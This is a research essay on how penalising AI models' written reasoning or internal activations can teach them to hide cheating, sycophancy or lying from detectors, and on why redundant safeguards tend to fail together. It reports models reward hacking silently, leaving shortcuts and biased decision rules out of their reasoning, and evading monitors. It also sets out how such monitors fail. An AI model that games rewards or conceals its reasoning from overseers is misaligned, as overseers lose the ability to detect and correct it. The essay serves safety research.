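For example, suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for passing the tests, loses 1 for stating an intent to cheat, and can honestly solve 30% of the tasks. Its average reward is then 0.3 for honest work, 0 for open cheating and 1 for silent cheating. The penalty makes open cheating less rewarding than honest work, which could explain the early improvement, but silent cheating gets the highest reward once the model finds it.

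*Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Learned from Output Supervision Can Generalise to Unseen Tasks* (Hadida et al., 2026) reports a similar result for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Hadida and colleagues penalised sycophantic reasoning in two Qwen3 models. The models learned to write reasoning that the judge accepted, but their final answers were still sycophantic.

Neither experiment measured activations. Both judges read only text, so training didn't reward the models for encoding the same text differently. The activations could still have changed as a side effect. Written reasoning, unlike a final answer, affects the activations that produce the rest of the response. If the model no longer writes "I'll skip the tests", it can't refer back to that sentence and has to carry the plan in its activations or work it out again. A penalty on text could therefore change where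 the plan is stored without changing the model's concept of cheating.

### The accident at Google

Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally extended a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning during a training run. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

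The 61% is a poor measure of how much the behaviour improved. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts before the penalty and mentioned 89 of them in its reasoning. If both figures describe the same tasks, it would have taken about 55 afterwards and mentioned 35. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 20. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have overestimated the improvement and missed the increase in unmentioned ones.

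These figures compare what the model did with what it wrote, so they show a loss of disclosure. The model may still recognise the shortcut but leave it out of its written reasoning. Or it may no longer class the move as a shortcut and so have nothing to mention, like the assistant that no longer applies its concept of deception to its own denials. The first explanation is simpler, because leaving out a sentence is enough to avoid the penalty, and changing the concept as well would bring no further reward. The accident is therefore not evidence of a concept-level change, although it doesn't rule one out.

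Google states in its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon that it avoids training directly against its monitors because it wants to keep the reasoning useful (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

### Exposure too small to show up in a score

Other companies have made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Anthropic's Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 models.

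OpenAI found that graders had seen the reasoning in some of its training runs too, and concluded that this probably had no substantial effect. Part of its evidence was that a score from *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. The score multiplies a monitor's true positive rate (the share of bad cases it catches) by its true negative rate (the share of good cases it clears).

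Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI but describes a change that the score could miss. The affected grader was used in 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose the model mentioned a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of those episodes, and the grader lowered its reward each time. Only 15 in a million training episodes would be penalized. In a very large training run, that might still teach the model to leave such goals out of its reasoning. The rest of its reasoning would stay the same, and so would the score. The review puts the chance that training suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%.

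If the model did learn to leave out such statements, it might still have the goals. A developer would then lose evidence of misalignment, even if the reasoning still revealed most harmful actions.

### Penalties on the answer that reach the reasoning

Hiding the reasoning from the detector doesn't fully protect it. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on LessWrong, describes a task the model can't solve honestly because the researchers added a random number to the correct answer. To pass, the model has to alter the program that checks its answer or read the expected answer from it. In one version, the model writes a short explanation of its command, and a judge penalises it for mentioning there that it reads the checking program. The judge sees only the explanation, not the command or the reasoning. Early in training, the reasoning openly discusses the checking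 program. The researchers found that penalising the output alone can make such reasoning less revealing.

The note proposes two mechanisms. To see the first, write c for the reasoning, o for the output, r for the task reward and s(o) for the judge's score. Reinforcement learning then changes the weights in the direction

E[(r − λs(o)) · (∇log π(c) + ∇log π(o | c))]

Multiplying this out gives the term −λs(o)∇log π(c), which makes reasoning less likely if it tends to lead to penalised outputs. If the model openly discusses the checking program in its reasoning, it is probably more likely to mention it in the explanation, so training discourages both. A developer can avoid directly discouraging the reasoning by leaving that term out of the update.

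The second mechanism remains because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output, so a habit learned in one can carry over to the other. Using separate models for reasoning and output prevents this. With both remedies, the model that writes the reasoning learns only from success at the task.

Carry-over through shared weights could occur because training changed the concept itself or because it taught the model a general habit of not writing about the checking program. The text alone isn't enough to tell which.

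### Less readable reasoning without a detector

Reasoning can become less informative even when no one penalises it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied two abilities that could make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. The first is solving problems without written reasoning, which improves with some architecture changes and with better pretraining, measured by how well the model predicts text. A LessWrong post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link between this ability and pretraining. The second is controlling the reasoning on request, which can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on model-generated data.

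Models' control over their reasoning has increased quickly. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in OpenAI's tests on reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to modify its reasoning in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%.

This does not measure concealment, however. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies, and Inc. Russia reports that in some of their tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the control task and the evaluation. In OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests that instruct it to do so. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary,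 seemingly unrelated text.

These abilities affect what a penalty can achieve. If a model needs written steps to carry out a shortcut, it will succeed less often when it leaves them out. Mowshowitz notes that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning, but that this hurts its performance on hard tasks. Skipping a test takes little planning, so a penalty on the text could suppress any mention of it while barely reducing the model's success at it. As models learn to do more without writing, they will probably be able to take a wider range of shortcuts silently.

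Models sometimes leave the real basis for their decisions out of their written reasoning even before they are trained against a detector. *Do models say what they learn?* describes training a 7-billion-parameter model to approve or reject loans according to biased rules, such as approving all Canadians. The model learned to decide by nationality or gender but rarely mentioned either in its reasoning. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

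Reading the reasoning can make a detector worse. Exame also reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it read only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, reading the reasoning had made the monitor much better. It is unclear why the results differ, though a plausible justification in the reasoning could have persuaded the monitor that an action was acceptable.

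A control model trained without the penalty matters here too, because comparing a new model with last year's would mix the effect of the penalty with the effects of changes in pretraining and architecture.

### An internal measure of deference

A small Stanford course project from 2026 measured both text and activations in the same model. A student trained Qwen2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions in which the user first states a wrong answer as their belief. A language-model judge scored each response from 0 to 100 on how far it deferred to that belief. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus the judge's score divided by 100.

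The internal measure was how far the average activation at layer 20 lay along a direction for sycophancy. The student found this direction by contrasting instructions to please the user with instructions to be honest. Pushing the activations along it raised the model's sycophancy score from 4 to 90, so the direction affects behaviour.

The table gives the changes from the original model on 200 new questions.

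| Reward | Judge's score | Internal measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | −2.97 | −0.06 |
| Correctness and judge penalty, first run | −4.43 | +0.29 |
| Correctness and judge penalty, second run | −7.48 | +0.22 |
| Correctness, judge penalty and penalty on the internal measure | −1.69 | −2.76 |

With the judge penalty, the judge's deference scores fell while the internal measure rose. The rise appeared in both runs but was only about a tenth of the measure's standard deviation across questions, which was 2.22. The model also answered 5 to 8 percentage points more questions correctly, which makes it doubtful that it had become more deferential. It may have learned wording that gets a low score from the judge but a high score on the sycophancy direction.

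A fixed-text comparison supports this. In the first run, the original model's activations on the new responses gave a rise of 0.32, close to the trained model's 0.29. So the change came from the wording. The project found that two detectors gave conflicting results on the same text, not that the model had hidden its deference internally.

The last row, where the reward also penalised the internal measure computed from the original model's activations, is more informative about activations. On the trained model's responses, the measure fell by 2.01 when computed from the original model's activations and by 2.76 when computed from the trained model's. About 27% of the larger fall therefore came from changed activations, even though the reward didn't depend on the trained model's activations. The judge's score hardly changed. This was a single run with no second probe or intervention on the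 trained model, so it can't show whether the change in activations was an exploit or a concept-level change.

*When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026) also measured internal states during reinforcement learning. Its coding models could exploit the environment instead of solving the task, and the projection of their internal states onto a direction for shortcuts rose and fell with this behaviour. This is encouraging for detectors that read internal states, but it doesn't show what happens when training penalises written reasoning.

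### What the larger studies could have measured

To tell the mechanisms apart, Baker et al. and Google would have needed activations from just before each act of cheating, in models trained with and without the penalty. A probe that detected shortcuts in the original model could then show whether the model trained with the penalty still represents a shortcut as a shortcut when its written reasoning doesn't mention it.

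If the model's written reasoning mentions most of its shortcuts, this probe can learn to detect the mentions. Its score would then fall when the mentions stopped, even if the model's representation of the concept were intact. The developer should therefore test the probe on shortcuts that the original model took without mentioning them. At Google's rate of 11.2%, a sample of 1,000 shortcuts from before the penalty would contain about 112 unmentioned ones.

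Suppose the probe gives these silent shortcuts an average score of 0.70 and honest solutions 0.10. If silent shortcuts still score about 0.70 after the penalty, the model has probably only stopped disclosing them. If they score 0.20, the cause could be new wording, an exploit or a change in the concept, and the developer would need the fixed-text comparison, held-out probes and deletion of the old direction to distinguish between them.

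## How far one failed safeguard predicts another

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. They might combine a lie detector, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and behavioural tests, hoping that at least one will catch a lie the others miss. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques across seven failure modes, and points out that this defence in depth adds no protection if every technique fails under the same conditions. If two safeguards each miss 10% of lies, the share that gets past both could be anything from 0% to 10%. Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s, when they ran several separately written programs side by side so that a bug in one wouldn't bring down an aircraft.

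### Hard cases and joint failure

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how often such programs fail together. Their argument also applies to detectors that a developer builds separately but in the same way. Let θ be the chance that a detector built this way misses a particular case. It might be low for a blunt lie and high for a subtle one. Two such detectors both miss that case with probability θ × θ = θ². Averaging over all cases gives the chance that both miss a random one:

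P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The last step rearranges the definition of variance, Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])², to give E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ). A developer who multiplied the two miss rates would get (E[θ])². Variance is never negative, so the rate of joint misses is at least as high as this product, and the two are equal only if every case is equally hard.

Suppose 5% of lies are hard, with a probability θ = 0.8 that any given detector misses them, and the other 95% have a θ of about 0.063. Each detector misses 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.063 = 10% of lies. Both miss 0.05 × 0.64 + 0.95 × 0.004 = 3.6%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. When the first detector misses a lie, the second misses it 36% of the time. Hard lies make up 89% of those that get past both detectors.

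Adding detectors of the same kind helps less than it would if they failed independently. If the developer investigates whenever any of three detectors flags an answer, 2.6% of these lies get through, compared with 0.1% under independence. This policy also increases false alarms. If the developer instead goes by the majority of three, 5.6% get through, and adding detectors never brings this much below 5%, because most detectors miss the hard lies. Eckhardt and Lee found the same limit for programs. In one of their hypothetical examples, the average program fails on 1 input in 5,000. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen in their model.

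*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) finds that monitors and the models they protect both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. Their failures therefore overlap on harmful requests that are phrased less explicitly, even when the user isn't trying to evade detection.

### Safeguards of different designs

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the programs come from the same development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the processes differ, so that a case can be hard for one and easy for another. With θ_A and θ_B for the two chances of missing a case,

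P(both miss) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose detector B also misses 80% of one twentieth of lies and about 6.3% of the rest, but its hard lies are different from A's. Both detectors then miss 0.86% of lies, slightly less than the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

A developer can't assume this, though. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report a negative correlation in one experiment, where researchers had planted the errors deliberately, but see no way to justify assuming one in a real application. They also warn that a more different safeguard can be a worse choice if it is less reliable. For example, if B missed 40% of all lies regardless of kind, its failures would be independent of A's, but 4% of lies would get past both. If the developer used a second copy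 of A's design instead of B, 3.6% would get past both.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

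The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so writing the programs at different universities didn't prevent shared failures.

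Some of the shared faults were conceptual. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Similarly, A might miss every lie that a detector with a lower miss rate misses, in which case adding A to that detector would catch no more lies.

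Algirdas Avizienis, who had championed the method, and several of his former students objected that the programmers had worked too casually and that 200 test inputs were too few to accept a program. They contrasted the result with a UCLA study that found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answer that their programs failed less often than the programs in the earlier UCLA experiments that published failure rates. They also say that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, later tested 20 other programs and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

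The reply is convincing on the question the experiment was designed to test. But it doesn't establish how strongly failures correlate in other software, let alone in AI detectors, and Knight and Leveson say that their result may not extend to other programs. Redundancy can still help. Littlewood and colleagues note that majority votes among three of these programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups of three did worse than some individual programs.

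The most important point for a developer is that two detectors can miss the same lies even if their weights, designs and training examples are unrelated. Comparing how their teams built them is a useful start, but the developer also has to run both on the same cases.

### Why the rates change during training

These joint miss rates assume a fixed mix of cases. Training against detector A changes the mix, because lies that A misses earn more reward. In the example of two similar detectors, each misses 10% of lies and both miss 3.6%. If training eliminates every lie that A catches and leaves the rest in their original proportions, the second detector will miss 36% of the remaining lies instead of 10%. A developer can predict this before training by dividing the joint miss rate (3.6%) by A's miss rate (10%).

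Training may favour the hard lies more strongly than this, since they evade A more reliably. If only hard lies remain, B misses 80% of them. The two detectors with different hard lies would do better under the first kind of selection, with B missing only 8.6% of the lies that get past A.

But training can also produce lies that weren't in the original sample, or new activations for lies that were. The old joint miss rate is then of little use, because nobody has measured θ for these cases. A concept-level change could make both detectors miss almost everything, even if their misses were negatively correlated before training. A shared artefact could have the same effect if both detectors put a large weight on a direction along which activations hardly varied before training.

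Repairing detectors can make their failures more alike too. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, extended the earlier models to programs that developers correct after testing. If the developers use the same tests for both programs, the chance that both still fail on a given input is

P(both fail) = ζ² + Var(ξ)

where ξ is the chance that a program still fails on that input after a particular set of tests, and ζ is the average of ξ over all the sets the developers might have used. With separate tests for each program, only ζ² remains.

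Suppose a developer repairs two lie detectors with newly labelled lies, and each set of examples has an even chance of including denials about child safety. A detector learns to catch such denials if its examples include them and otherwise goes on missing them. Both detectors miss the denials 50% of the time if they share one set, but 25% of the time if each has a separately collected set. When labelled lies are scarce, it may still be better to use all of them for both detectors. Popov and Littlewood make the same point about tests that take a lot of work to create but little to run. Correcting two programs with both sets of tests leaves fewer joint failures than correcting each program with only one set.

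### What a held-out detector says about the next one

The mechanism behind A's failure can play the same role as case difficulty did earlier. Most detectors probably face a hard problem if training changed the model's concept, but not if it produced a detector-specific exploit. The probabilities below are made up for illustration and apply to a case in which A's score has fallen but the model is still lying.

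| Mechanism | Probability | Chance that another detector fails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-level change | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Shared artefact | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Detector-specific exploit | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The products sum to a 0.46 probability that another detector fails. The developer now tests a held-out detector, B, and wants to know what the result implies for a third detector, C.

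**If B still works**, the developer multiplies each mechanism's probability by the chance that B would survive it. This gives 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for concept-level change, 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for a shared artefact and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for an exploit, or 0.54 in total. Dividing by the total gives updated probabilities of 0.06, 0.11 and 0.83. The chance that C fails is therefore

(0.03 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.1) / 0.54 ≈ 0.21

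**If B fails**, the developer uses the products in the table instead. The updated probabilities are 0.59, 0.30 and 0.11, and the chance that C fails is

(0.27 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1) / 0.46 ≈ 0.75

B's result greatly changes the estimate of whether C will fail because it is evidence about the mechanism, even though B and C don't directly influence each other. The estimate also depends on the starting probabilities. If the developer had started with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the chance of C failing would be 0.13 after B survived and 0.58 after B failed.

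The calculation assumes that B's and C's failures are independent once the mechanism is known. That is doubtful if the same team built both. Suppose B and C have the same training data, so that a shared artefact defeats both or neither. The chance that C fails then rises to 0.84 if B failed and drops to 0.13 if B survived. The lower figure is less reassuring than it looks, because C is now almost a copy of B and its survival would add little to the protection B already provides.

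Other tests can give evidence about the mechanism without using up a detector. For example, deleting the old concept direction might reduce lying as much as it did in the original model. If the developer takes this result to rule out a concept-level change, the probability is 0.29 for the shared artefact and 0.71 for the exploit, and the chance that another detector fails drops from 0.46 to 0.27.

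### What would defeat each pair

A 0.9 chance that the second safeguard also fails after a concept-level change is plausible for a second probe on the same layer, but too high for a test that compares the assistant's answers with its log. The table shows how different pairs of safeguards are most likely to fail together, assuming the developer doesn't refit any detector.

| Pair | What would defeat both | What one of them should survive |
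|---|---|---|
| Two linear probes on one layer | Relocation, re-encoding or an artefact of shared training data | An exploit of one probe's own error |
| Two probes with different layers or designs | A concept-level change that affects both layers, or an artefact of shared data | A change confined to one layer, or an exploit of how one probe combines tokens |
| A probe and a reader of reasoning | A narrower concept of deception, or silence about the plan if the probe had learned to detect written mentions | Relocation, re-encoding or an exploit in the activations alone |
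| A probe and behavioural tests | Lying only in situations that the developer doesn't test or collect examples from | Any change in activations while the model still lies during tests |
| A reader of reasoning and behavioural tests | Silent lying in untested situations | Silence about lies that the tests cover |

Two probes on the same layer are the weakest pair, because every mechanism in the updating example except the exploit can defeat both. Making one of the probes nonlinear doesn't necessarily solve this. If the concept moves to a direction that neither probe gives any weight, both fail, and the nonlinear probe's flexibility helps only after the developer refits it.

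Relocation alone shouldn't affect a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, since the model can still write that it plans to hide the incident. It would be more worrying if the model stopped classing its denial as deceptive. The probe would then score the denial as honest, and the model might describe it in its reasoning as a sensible way to protect the company.

The two channels can also improve together. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that makes a model's written reasoning more informative. On all three benchmarks, this training made two language-model monitors and a linear probe better at predicting from partial reasoning whether the final response would be safe. The probe read activations at the end of the partial text, so it may have benefited from what the model had just written. If so, training that makes the reasoning less informative could harm both the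 monitors and the probe, although this experiment didn't test that.

Reasoning monitors also have blind spots even without training that creates them. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), they work best against harms that require complex reasoning and miss those that don't. The industry body therefore recommends them as one of several safeguards. Denying an incident to the CFO takes little reasoning, so a probe or a check against the log would be a better main safeguard against that.

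Behavioural tests differ most from the other safeguards because they check what the assistant did, regardless of how it represents or describes its actions. But they can catch only lies the assistant tells during the test. If it lies only when nobody keeps a log, the tests miss those lies, and the developer also has no labelled examples of them for fitting a probe.

### The dispute over training on model internals

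On 5 February 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, published Thomas McGrath's essay "Intentionally Designing the Future of AI". The next day, a LessWrong post, *goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026), objected that optimising against a technique for inspecting models eventually degrades it. The post said Goodfire's approach might be different, since the company proposed to split the gradient into meaningful components and choose which to apply, but that it was unclear whether this would help.

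The objection follows Zvi Mowshowitz's rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process that produced it or on a technique for analysing that process. He argues that they need the technique to find out when the model is misbehaving.

Defenders of training on internals reply that every training signal, including a grade for the final output, is an imperfect proxy for good behaviour. They consider the practice acceptable if developers keep other methods in reserve to check the result. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) tentatively argues for being more open to training on such proxies, but accepts that this also partly favours misbehaviour that is harder to detect.

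Critics worry that a detector held in reserve may also be compromised, either because it shares the training detector's weaknesses or because a company accidentally uses it in training. Redwood Research describes repeated failures of the second kind at Anthropic. One error affected three models, and an earlier one exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning to the training signal near the end of its training. Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because the company's priorities on the matter were unclear.

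Training only on outputs doesn't guarantee that the reserve stays intact either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) also shows that a penalty on the output can carry over to the reasoning. Mowshowitz's rule therefore leaves some indirect pressure on the reserve, even though it removes the direct pressure.

Some defences keep the gradient away from whatever the detector reads. Steven Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), agrees that the straightforward version of interpretability-in-the-loop training is almost certainly a bad idea for language models. He argues that a more brain-like system could avoid the most obvious problem by storing beliefs and desires separately. A detector could then read the beliefs and affect the reward, which would update only the desires. About a week later he added a correction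 saying that if the system happened to have a way of deceiving that the detector missed, the reward could still reinforce it. His design therefore makes it harder for training to create new kinds of lie but doesn't stop it from selecting lies that the detector already misses.

### Does the reserve fail separately?

The defenders' argument depends on the chance that the reserve still works *given that the model has evaded the training detector*, so a low miss rate before training isn't enough. With the invented probabilities above, a single reserve detector fails in 46% of such cases. If reserve detectors failed independently, two would both fail in 21% of cases and three would all fail in 10%. But they depend on the same mechanism, so the figures are 35% for two and 29% for three. Even ten would all fail in 11% of cases, because each has only a one-in-ten chance of working after a concept-level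 change.

A developer usually doesn't know that the model is still lying, and has to judge from whether the reserve flags anything. Suppose that when A's score falls, the lying has really stopped in 80% of training runs, and that the reserve never gives false alarms. If one reserve detector finds nothing, the chance that the model is still lying drops from 20% to

0.2 × 0.46 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.46) ≈ 10%

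If three find nothing, it drops to 7%. A developer who wrongly assumed that the three failed independently would put it at 2%.

The experiments give mixed support for the premise that safeguards fail separately. In Lyons Keenan and colleagues' models, evasion mostly worked against only one monitor design, but in McGuinness and colleagues' models it also worked against new monitors. Wong and colleagues' held-out judges used the same prompt as the training judge and lost at least 70% as much accuracy as it did, so they would have been poor backups.

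The premise is therefore more plausible for a reserve probe combined with a check against the log than for several probes, or several judges, of the same design. It is also more plausible when the training detector stays frozen. If the developer keeps refitting the detector during training, training puts pressure on everything a detector of that kind can learn to read. The runs with updated harmfulness probes were too short to show how much damage this would eventually do.

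Neither side can settle the matter with joint miss rates from ordinary data. A developer could instead train a smaller model, or a copy of the real one, against A until it evades A while still lying, and then count how often each reserve method catches the lies. For a realistic result, the trial should use the same kind of reward as the planned training and feed the detector's score into training in the same way, because a gradient through the probe and a penalty on the reward can lead to different kinds of evasion.

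The developer must also avoid tuning the real training until the reserve stops flagging the model. Adjusting the penalty, the data or the reward after each result selects for whatever the reserve misses, even if its scores never enter the loss. Discarding a flagged run and starting again with the same settings doesn't make the reserve's next result less reliable.
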